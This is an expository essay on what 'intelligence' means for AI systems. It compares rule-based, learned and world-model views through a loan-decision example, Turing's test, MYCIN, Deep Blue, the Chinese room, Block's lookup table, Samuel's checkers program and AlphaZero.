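# What "intelligence" means for AI systems: following instructions, learning what matters, and modelling the world

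## What a definition of machine intelligence has to settle

Machine intelligence is the ability of a computer system to do things that require intelligence when people do them, such as solving problems or learning from experience. This definition is circular, but researchers have never agreed on a better one. Some use the term to mean that a machine behaves well, regardless of how it works internally. Others mean that it works out for itself what matters, or that it can predict the effects of its actions. A program that decides on loan applications illustrates how much these meanings differ.

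### One loan program in four versions

In the simplest version, the rulebook, a manager at the lender writes all the rules. The program refuses anyone who earns under $42,000 a year or has missed a payment in the past two years, and approves everyone else. These are explicit rules, which are steps or conditions that people write and the program executes as written.

For the scorecard, the manager still lists what to look at, say income, existing debt and missed payments, but a computer works out from old loans how much each item should count. A common method is logistic regression. The program multiplies each item by a number, its weight, adds up the results, and turns the total *z* into a probability of default *p*:

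*z* = *b* + *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debt + *w*₃ × missed payments

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training picks the values of *b* and the *w*'s that best fit past loans. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes a model of this kind trained on records from the online lender LendingClub. The model refused one applicant with an income of $30,000, but would have accepted the same applicant with an income above $42,000 and everything else unchanged. The rulebook would treat this person the same way, but nobody wrote $42,000 into the scorecard. That figure depends on the weights and the applicant's other details, so it would be different for someone with heavier debts. People can still set the cut-off on the final probability. The simulated lender in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), for example, refuses anyone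 whose predicted risk of default exceeds 23%.

In the network version, nobody lists the criteria, meaning the features the system considers when it decides and the weight it gives each one. The program takes in the applicant's whole file, including bank transactions and the covering letter, and training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its predictions match the outcomes of past loans. Engineers also call these numbers weights, but there may be billions of them, and no single one corresponds to income or debt. They usually stay fixed once the developer releases the model.

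Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, tried something close to this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. Yang described each loan and borrower in words and asked whether the borrower would repay, without saying which facts to weigh. With a plain prompt, the model predicted that 1.7% of the loans would fail, but 12.3% did. It predicted 36.1% when asked to answer as a credit expert, and this fell to 27.6% when Yang added the platform's average figures to the prompt. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and adapting to information in the current session in this way is called in-context learning.

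A model's performance in a test depends a good deal on the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives, what it can do and what it can remember. GPT-3.5 explained 1.97% of the variation in lenders' returns with Yang's plainest prompt and 2.84% with the most elaborate, against 3.48% for a conventional machine-learning method. All of the gain came in prompts that included a conventional model's forecast, so it was partly due to the harness.

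The last version, the simulator, predicts what would happen to the borrower under each decision the lender could make, then chooses one. It has a world model, which is information inside a system that lets it predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. A scorecard can predict defaults well without one. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so high interest goes with default in old records, but nobody can tell from that pattern alone whether a lower rate would have prevented a particular default. As Yang points out, a lender sees only how a loan went at the rate it charged, not how it would have gone at another, so accuracy on real outcomes is necessary for good what-if predictions but doesn't guarantee them.

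Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, give the bare bones of such a simulator. Let ρ be the chance that an applicant repays. The expected gain to the bank, *u*, and the expected change in the borrower's credit score, Δ, are then

*u* = *u*₊ρ + *u*₋(1 − ρ)

Δ = *c*₊ρ + *c*₋(1 − ρ)

where the plus sign marks what follows repayment and the minus sign what follows default. In one of their simulations, repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. Take an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying. The borrower can expect to gain 0.75 × 75 − 0.25 × 150 = 18.75 points. The bank can expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, a loss equal to a quarter of the profit on a good loan. Lending helps the average borrower once ρ passes two thirds, but it pays the bank only above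 four fifths. Between those figures the same forecast leads to opposite decisions, depending on whose benefit the program serves. (Refusal, in this model, leaves the borrower's score unchanged on average.)

### Procedure, criteria and objective

The objective determines whose benefit counts. It is the quantity that people build or train a system to increase, such as profit, games won or prediction accuracy. The objective is separate from both the criteria and the procedure, which are also separate from each other. The procedure is the series of steps that lead from an application to a decision. People can supply any of the three or leave it to the machine.

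| Version | Procedure | Criteria | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | People write it | People choose and weigh them | People choose it, and it stays in their heads |
| Scorecard | People choose the formula and cut-off | People list them, training weighs them | People choose it |
| Network | Mostly the result of training | Training finds and weighs them | People choose it |
| Simulator | People write "predict each outcome, then pick the best" | Training or people | People choose it |

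These categories overlap. People wrote the network's training algorithm step by step, so explicit rules still govern how it learns. People also decided which records to keep. A world model does not have to be learned, since Liu and colleagues set the 75 and the 150 themselves.

People choose the objective in every row, and a careless choice can make a poor program look good. The LendingClub scorecard was right 85% of the time. In Yang's sample of 894,013 loans from the same lender, 12.24% failed, so a program that approved everybody would have been right about 88% of the time on loans like those. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies a subtler problem. A loan can pay for training that leads to a raise, or it can become debt the borrower cannot repay, and the same people later apply to the same program again. If the lender counts only its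 mistakes, its results can improve because its applicants have become less creditworthy, since correctly refusing them does not count as a mistake.

In researchers' terms, the program is an agent, which acts in an environment and observes the results, and the borrowers are part of that environment. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does. An agent can learn a policy by trial and error, in this case by keeping whatever raised profit. Researchers call an agent model-free if they trained it to act well without a separate component that predicts the environment. They disagree about whether such training can still produce a world model inside the network.

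None of the four programs changes itself. Self-optimisation means that a system changes its own parameters, criteria, methods or code to do better on an objective. US lenders do something similar by hand. Under the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a federal lending rule, a lender that wants its scoring system to count as statistically sound must recheck it periodically and adjust it to keep its predictions good. A program that did this to itself would be self-optimising, but only at lending. General intelligence is competence across a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. Definitions of it differ on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform and how to test it. A scorecard has no general intelligence, however well it judges loans. GPT-3.5 judged loans poorly, but it could also do other kinds of task, such as writing an essay.

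### Why there is no agreed definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Anne Anastasi, also a psychologist, defined it as the abilities needed to survive and advance within a particular culture, which would make it vary from culture to culture.

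The AI researchers' definitions differ on which of the loan programs count as intelligent. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked for behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within limits of speed and complexity. A well-made rulebook might meet that standard, at least for lending. Hideyuki Nakashima required that the criteria for handling information properly be "not predefined" but acquired as the system goes, which rules out the rulebook and arguably the scorecard. For Roger Schank, "Intelligence means getting better over time." On that view, all four programs fail once the lender stops training them.

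Legg and Hutter think the definitions disagree less than they seem to. They argue that most describe an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal and adapts to different goals and surroundings, and they build their own definition from these features. They had already published a formal version of that definition, so they were not neutral when they collected the others. The shared features leave open the hard question of whether a system can count as intelligent when people have told it how to decide.

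"Intelligence" is hard to define partly because people use the word for different purposes. Psychologists use it to compare people, while legislators need a definition that determines which systems a law covers. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital in the EU's AI Act, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System*, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

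The line is hard to draw consistently. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the definition as decisive for the Act's scope but say that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a lawyers' commentary, found no obvious logic in which examples counted as AI systems and which did not. American lending law draws a similar line for a different purpose. Regulation B classes any method without a sound statistical basis in past applicants as "judgmental", which puts the rulebook in the same category as a loan officer's hunch.

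Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, observes that philosophers have seldom kept intelligence and consciousness properly apart, but they are separable, at least as questions. Intelligence here means what a system can do and learn to do, and one can ask whether a program lends money well without asking whether it feels anything. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats the objection that machines lack felt experience as one about consciousness, which a definition of intelligence need not answer.

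### Carnap's four tests

People can still compare definitions of intelligence even if none is simply correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar dispute over "probability", and in 1950 he set out a method he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's four tests for the replacement concept to intelligence, as the AI researcher Pei Wang did earlier.

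First, the new concept should be similar enough to ordinary use to serve in most cases where people used the old one. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what people meant by the word. The match doesn't have to be perfect. "Fish" once included whales, and zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful.

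An exact definition needs clear rules for applying the term. Chen adds that its words must mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" is a poor word to use in the definition, because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

Carnap judged a concept's fruitfulness by how many general laws it helps to state. Temperature, as a number, appears in many laws of physics that could not be stated using only "warm" and "warmer". Chen turns fruitfulness into two practical checks: whether researchers can afford to run the test, and whether whoever does better on it also tends to do better in similar real situations.

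Simplicity ranks last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that did about equally well on the rest.

Chen's trial of IQ scores as a definition of intelligence shows that the criteria for a good definition can conflict. IQ is fairly exact, and it is fruitful for people because scores correlate with success at school. But it leaves out infants, animals and anyone who cannot sit the test. Average scores have also risen by something like 5 to 25 points a generation, faster than many scholars believe intelligence has. Its fruitfulness for machines is doubtful, since a model may score well only because its training data included similar questions. A special IQ test for machines might help, but "an IQ of 130" would then have two meanings. IQ is also less simple than it looks, because the single number is a weighted sum of subtest scores, scaled to the spread of human results.

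The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way only changes the subject. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on him, that many old problems arise from vague wording and disappear when stated precisely. The same dispute comes up whenever someone proposes a measure of machine intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* responds that if intelligence is a real kind in nature, the proposed measure captures it, and if not, the measure still tracks a physical quantity that helps to explain things. The second claim is reasonable, but the first assumes that the measure has found the right kind, which is what a critic would doubt.

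"Intelligence" may need more than one definition. Chen wants a single definition that fits both people and machines, but Carnap's method allows several for different purposes. In his work on probability, Carnap concluded that people who disagreed about the term had two concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both.

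### Five views and where they part

Someone who calls a machine intelligent may mean that it follows the right rules, whoever wrote them, or that it has learned for itself what matters. Others judge a machine by its results, either how well it reaches goals in a wide range of environments or how quickly it learns new skills. Some take the capacity to improve oneself as the mark of intelligence. A fifth view, which includes Chen's own proposal, is that intelligence means modelling the world well enough to make predictions and benefit from them. People who hold these views disagree first about whether it matters that people told a system how to decide. They also disagree about whether a generally capable agent must have a world model, whether language models already contain one, and whether better world modelling is progress toward general intelligence.

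## The view that following the right rules can be intelligence

If a machine counts as intelligent because it behaves well, it doesn't matter that people wrote its rules. The lender's rulebook would then have a very narrow intelligence, and a large enough set of good rules could have general intelligence. The case for this view combines two ideas. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their behaviour alone, and the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon offered a theory of why rules for handling symbols should be enough to produce intelligent behaviour.

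### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, then says which is which. Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, but the judge may ask about anything from poetry to chess. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

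A machine could fail Turing's imitation game and still think. Turing granted that its thinking might be so unlike a person's that a judge would notice, just as slow arithmetic would give away a person pretending to be a machine. But he argued that this objection would not matter if a machine did play the game well.

The machines in the game follow rules by definition. Turing compared the digital computer to a clerk who calculates from a book of rules and may not depart from them. The computer's rules are a list of instructions in memory, and a different list makes the same machine do a different job. With enough memory and speed, one computer can therefore imitate any machine that moves from one state to the next in definite steps. If any machine of that kind could play the game well, such a computer with the right rules could too.

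### Symbols and search

Turing did not say what the right rules would look like. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) proposed that intelligence requires a kind of machine they called a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns, such as marks on paper or charges in a memory chip. The system combines symbols into expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and delete expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also designate one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out.

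Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system.

Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and accepted that it could turn out to be false. They cited twenty years of programs that played games, scheduled work and handled some language as evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence. Their evidence that such systems were necessary came from psychologists who had modelled human problem solving with symbol-handling programs. They also counted the lack of an equally detailed rival theory as support for the hypothesis.

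Neural networks have since become that rival. Newell and Simon claimed that an intelligent system would itself work with symbols that designate things, and the individual weights in a network don't obviously designate anything. A network usually runs on a digital computer, but if that were enough to confirm the hypothesis, "necessary" would mean much less than they intended.

Newell and Simon proposed that a system solves problems with symbols through heuristic search. It generates possible solutions and tests them, using rules of thumb to choose what to try next. It needs the rules of thumb because the possibilities multiply. With *B* options at each step, there are *B*^*D* sequences of *D* steps. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁴, or roughly 1.5 million, possible sequences of four moves.

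Newell and Simon therefore thought that an intelligent system was one that could avoid most of the search. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a checkerboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? A program could try every arrangement, or it could avoid that search by using the colours of the squares. The missing corners have the same colour, but each domino must cover one square of each colour, so the answer is no. Newell and Simon would have considered a program that found this argument for itself highly intelligent, but they admitted that researchers had barely begun to study how a program might do so.

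### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and close to 500 by 1978. According to van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, MYCIN's designers wanted each rule to be a self-contained piece of medical knowledge, with conditions and a conclusion to draw if they held.

Every fact and rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through a rule for identifying bacteria. If an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, there is strong evidence, 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the three findings have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The program takes the weakest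 and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

certainty = min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

The 0.8 came from a specialist's judgement, and the program's designers did not treat these numbers as probabilities.

Rules form a chain when the conclusion of one is a condition of another. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the idea in miniature: from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", a program that has A can conclude C. MYCIN mostly worked in the other direction, starting with what it needed to establish and looking for rules that could establish it. In a consultation that van Melle reproduces, it was trying to find out which organisms needed treatment, and it went through these rules:

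1. An organism definitely needs treatment (1.0) if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is causing significant disease.
2. There is strong evidence of significant disease (0.9) if the sample came from a normally sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant.
3. There is weak evidence that the organism is a contaminant (0.4) if it came from blood, is Gram-positive and had penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, added to its culture.

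The program could not apply the last rule without a fact from the laboratory, so it asked the doctor whether anyone had added penicillinase. If the answers rule out contamination and the source was certainly sterile, rule 2 gives a certainty of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 for significant disease, and rule 1 then gives a certainty of min(1.0, 1.0, 0.9) × 1.0 = 0.9 that the organism needs treatment. The designers had set the threshold for a "known" identity at 0.2 after some trial and error, so the organism's identity counted as known in this consultation even though the program's conclusion, a type of streptococcus, had a certainty of only 0.29.

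When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted it, and type WHY again to see the rule above that one. Specialists had written the rules, and the program combined them into an answer that nobody had written in advance, sometimes a better one than a specialist would have reached unaided. In a blinded trial that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, outside experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis acceptable, a higher rating than any of the five Stanford specialists in the trial received.

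### Deep Blue

Newell and Simon doubted that a computer would ever play good chess by brute force. They wrote that nothing in theory ruled it out, but that experience with large searches had made it look less promising. They noted that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, because they recognise about 50,000 patterns that suggest what to do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

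Deep Blue looked several moves ahead and assumed that its opponent would choose the best reply. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the program with a score of +3 or −5, while another allows +1 or 0. The program plays the second, because the worst that can happen is 0. The scores come from an evaluation function, which at its simplest is a weighted sum of features of the position, like the sum inside the lender's scorecard. Deep Blue's version had about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and its engineers built most of it by hand with advice from grandmasters. The program also ignored lines that could not affect its choice and searched further along forcing ones, so it did not rely on speed alone. Still, it searched vastly more than any grandmaster does, which Newell and Simon had thought a poor way to play well. It could do nothing except play chess, and people had told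 it what to look for on the board. (AlphaZero, a later program, learned its own evaluation by playing against itself.)

### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised the obvious objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". By the same reasoning, the skill in MYCIN belongs to its specialists and the skill in Deep Blue to its engineers.

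Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted this was largely because he calculated carelessly. But he thought that people who say a machine can never surprise us assume that anyone who has a fact in mind sees all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

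A machine's ability to surprise us proves little about its intelligence, since dice can surprise us too. Turing made a better point, which is that knowing a set of rules doesn't mean knowing all their consequences. Deep Blue's engineers wrote the rules it followed, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov. The machine worked out what those rules implied in each position, which was most of the work.

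Turing's other reply was that people could order a machine to learn. He estimated that sixty programmers might write all the instructions for his game in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. Rewards and punishments convey little information, so the teacher would also give the machine orders in a symbolic language. Turing taught a simple machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

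A machine that follows fixed rules and yet changes them seems paradoxical. Turing resolved this by separating the rules for learning, which stay the same, from the rules the machine learns, which are temporary. He compared this to the US Constitution, under which ordinary laws change. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what happened inside the machine. If so, the teacher could hardly have ordered what happened there, which answers Lovelace's objection but also gives up part of the rule-following view. People still write the rules by which the machine learns, as Arthur Samuel did for a checkers program in the 1950s, but they no longer write all the rules by which it decides.

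### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program could be enough for understanding, however good its answers. In his thought experiment, Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story and another is a list of questions about it, or that the symbols he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more of the story than he does, which is nothing.

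Some AI researchers answered that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle also considered the objection that the man would contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He accused his critics of insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese.

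Searle's own argument also assumes that a system inside a man can't understand anything the man doesn't, which the critics would deny. The dispute matters less if intelligence is a capability. A clerk could work through MYCIN's 500 rules by hand and arrive at a sound prescription without knowing what a streptococcus is. Even if neither the clerk nor the clerk with the rules understands medicine, the prescription is just as good. Similarly, Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument can't show that the room would be bad at answering questions.

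The room can answer questions about hamburgers, but it lacks the ability to pick one out on a table. *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, proposes a Total Turing Test, which a machine passes only if it can do everything people do with objects as well as with words. Harnad thinks Searle's argument does not work against this test, but adds that no test of behaviour can guarantee that a machine has a mind.

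### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block raises another objection to a purely behavioural definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines that programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and replies with its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types, but any wit in them comes from the programmers, and Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

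Block's argument doesn't apply to everything people program. He grants that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents worked hard to produce it. He objects to counting a machine as intelligent when it only echoes the intelligence of its programmers. Similarly, someone who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other will play brilliant chess without being any good at it. MYCIN is somewhere in between, because specialists wrote its rules but not its answers.

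Could anyone build the table? Suppose the judge types only 100 words, all from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom for each entry would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ universes. Most of the sequences are gibberish, and a single stock reply might do for all of those, but the table would still be too large. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Five such sentences make 100 words, so there would still be (10³⁰)⁵ = 10¹⁵⁰ grammatical inputs.

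Block arbitrarily supposes that only 10¹⁵ possible sentences make sense, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences, or about an hour. He also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say next. If the judge types half the sentences, that machine needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

Block responds to such numbers by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, one imaginable machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent refutes the definition. This seems right if one agrees that the table is not intelligent. A defender could amend the definition, in the spirit of Newell and Simon, to require sensible replies without an explosion of search. Block points out that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so the definition is no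 longer only about behaviour. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. Some version of the table might qualify if postponing the explosion is enough, but requiring a system to avoid it altogether might exclude people.

The first point is a serious problem for anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone, but less so for Newell and Simon, whose hypothesis was always about what happens inside the machine. The size of the table matters more when people judge real machines. No real machine can store the table, so one that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must be working out its replies from something far smaller. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of the right kind of processing, though it doesn't define intelligence.

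Humanlike conversation is weak evidence of intelligence when the test is short or the judge is trusting. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences back into questions. Block describes a version 200 lines long. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

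### Why rule systems proved brittle

Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, yet it may cause difficulty later. Turing denied that this proves people are not machines, since laws of nature could govern what people do even if no list of rules tells them how to act. But anyone who wants to build a machine by writing rules still has to deal with the exceptions.

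MYCIN's rules left out much that a doctor would take for granted. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight because the drug can discolour growing teeth. The rule did not mention teeth, so the program had no way to tell when the danger from an infection outweighed the damage. William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argues that rules like these summarise a model of disease that their authors never wrote down, and that stating the model would make the system easier to understand and modify. In 1984 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out that for a patient with cholera MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might well die of dehydration first.

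Writing down the missing knowledge was slow. Van Melle reports that specialists usually explained what they knew in English, and a programmer then turned it into rules. The simple format made MYCIN easy to follow, but it sometimes could not express how doctors decide. New rules could also interact with old ones in ways that the people writing them had not considered. Some specialists did find, however, that writing rules made their decisions more consistent.

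Cyc was the longest attempt to overcome this by sheer effort. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to record the common sense that programs like MYCIN lacked, for example that people who have died stay dead. Since many statements hold only in some settings, the staff sorted them into separate contexts, so that a vampire could exist in fiction but not in biology. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements. He had hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Cyc found some commercial uses but never reached that point. A larger Cyc might still succeed, but its supporters could not say how many statements would be enough, so it was hard to tell whether forty years of work had brought the goal much closer.

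Defenders of symbolic methods answer that the effort of writing rules by hand is no argument against using symbols, and that neural networks also fail in unexpected ways, with failures that are harder to trace. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a system like Cyc can show which statements led to a conclusion, and proposed combining it with language models, which are fluent but less reliable. MYCIN supports their point about showing the reasoning, since a doctor who doubted the program could type WHY and see the actual rule. Symbolic programs were also the best at ARC, a set of visual puzzles, for some years.

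In 2025 Marcus went further and argued that the leading systems were already partly symbolic. By then companies were letting their language models write and run computer code, which handles symbols by exact rules, and he credited some of the models' recent gains to this. That is a good reason to think that exact rules help an intelligent system, but it gives less support to the idea that following them is what makes a system intelligent. When a language model writes a program to solve a problem, the network has already interpreted the problem and chosen the method, whereas people did most of that work for MYCIN and Deep Blue.

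## The view that intelligence begins where a system learns what matters

People chose almost everything that MYCIN and Deep Blue took into account. One can argue that this choice is the part that takes intelligence, and that a machine becomes intelligent only when it makes some of the choice itself, by learning from experience which criteria matter rather than only applying its makers' judgement.

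A scoring function, like the weighted sums in the lender's scorecard and Deep Blue, makes clear what there is to learn. For an option with features *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on,

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + ...

A program picks the option with the highest score, and something has to supply the features, weights and objective that determine that score. Since the 1950s researchers have let machines learn the weights and then the features, but they have mostly set the objective themselves.

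### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early program that found its own weights. It played checkers by looking a few moves ahead, as Deep Blue later did in chess, and scoring the positions it could reach. Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, gave it the number of pieces on each side and 38 other features, such as how many moves each side had available. He didn't specify how much the 38 were worth, or even whether they were good or bad to have.

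During a game, the program could measure its progress only with the scoring function that Samuel wanted it to improve, so he had it compare two scores. The program scored a position directly, and after the next pair of moves it calculated a second score by looking ahead. The second score used more information, so if it was higher, the first had probably been too low. Samuel called the difference between the two scores delta.

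Suppose the program is one piece up, has three more moves available than its opponent, and is two points behind in control of the centre. The weights are 2 for pieces, 0.5 for moves and 0.5 for the centre, so

score = 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.5

Looking ahead then gives 4.5, so delta is 2. A simple modern rule changes each weight by a small fraction of delta, say 0.05, times the feature:

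new weight for moves = 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 0.8

new weight for the centre = 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 × (−2) = 0.3

If the weight for pieces stays at 2, the same position now scores 2 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 3.8, which is closer to 4.5. After thousands of such changes, the weights settle on values that make early scores agree with later ones.

Samuel used a less direct rule. His program tracked how often the sign of each feature's contribution matched the sign of delta, and gave the largest weights to the features that matched best. If one feature's correlation with delta was three times another's, its weight became 2³ = 8 times as large. The program used only 16 of the 38 features at a time. After each move, it marked the feature with the lowest correlation. A feature with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of the list replaced it.

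The program practised by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve it.

Alpha played very badly for seven games, but after 28 Samuel's testers called it a better-than-average player. The program could learn to play better than Samuel himself in eight to ten hours of play, which is a stronger reply to Lovelace than Turing's point about surprise. However, it had odd gaps, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that an improved version still could not outplay the masters.

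The list of features limited what the program could learn. Samuel left out some concepts that expert players seemed to use because he could not define them. He tried some abstract measures that ignored the usual checkers concepts, but they did not work well on their own. He wanted the program to invent its own features but admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do it.

### Features that nobody listed

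Samuel knew of a more general approach, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought practical machines of this kind were a long way off because the networks people could build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He chose the method that already worked, even though each new task would need new programming.

A neural network computes its own features from raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. If the raw inputs are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, a typical feature is

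*f*ⱼ = max(0, *v*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *v*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + ...)

Training adjusts the *v*'s as well as the *w*'s. If a larger *f*ⱼ would have reduced the error, training changes the *v*'s slightly so that similar inputs produce a larger *f*ⱼ next time. Modern networks have many layers, each of which computes features from the ones below. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained such a network to recognise objects in photographs. In that year's competition, its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry, which used features that people had designed. The network's first layer had learned to detect edges and patches of colour, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

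AlphaZero applied the same idea to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who described it in *Science* in 2018, gave it the rules of each game and the result of each game it finished, but no human games and no list of features. Its network takes in the position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move, along with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program uses these to guide a search of possible continuations, and the search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. After playing a game against itself to the end, with result *z*, it adjusts the network to reduce

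(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first part is large when the forecast was wrong. If the network gave its side a *v* of 0.2 and that side won, this part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

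AlphaZero learned what matters in chess by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours, using a network and a search method that people had designed. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero was far more selective in its search, examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found that the network's internal activity encoded many concepts that human players use, such as which side was ahead in pieces.

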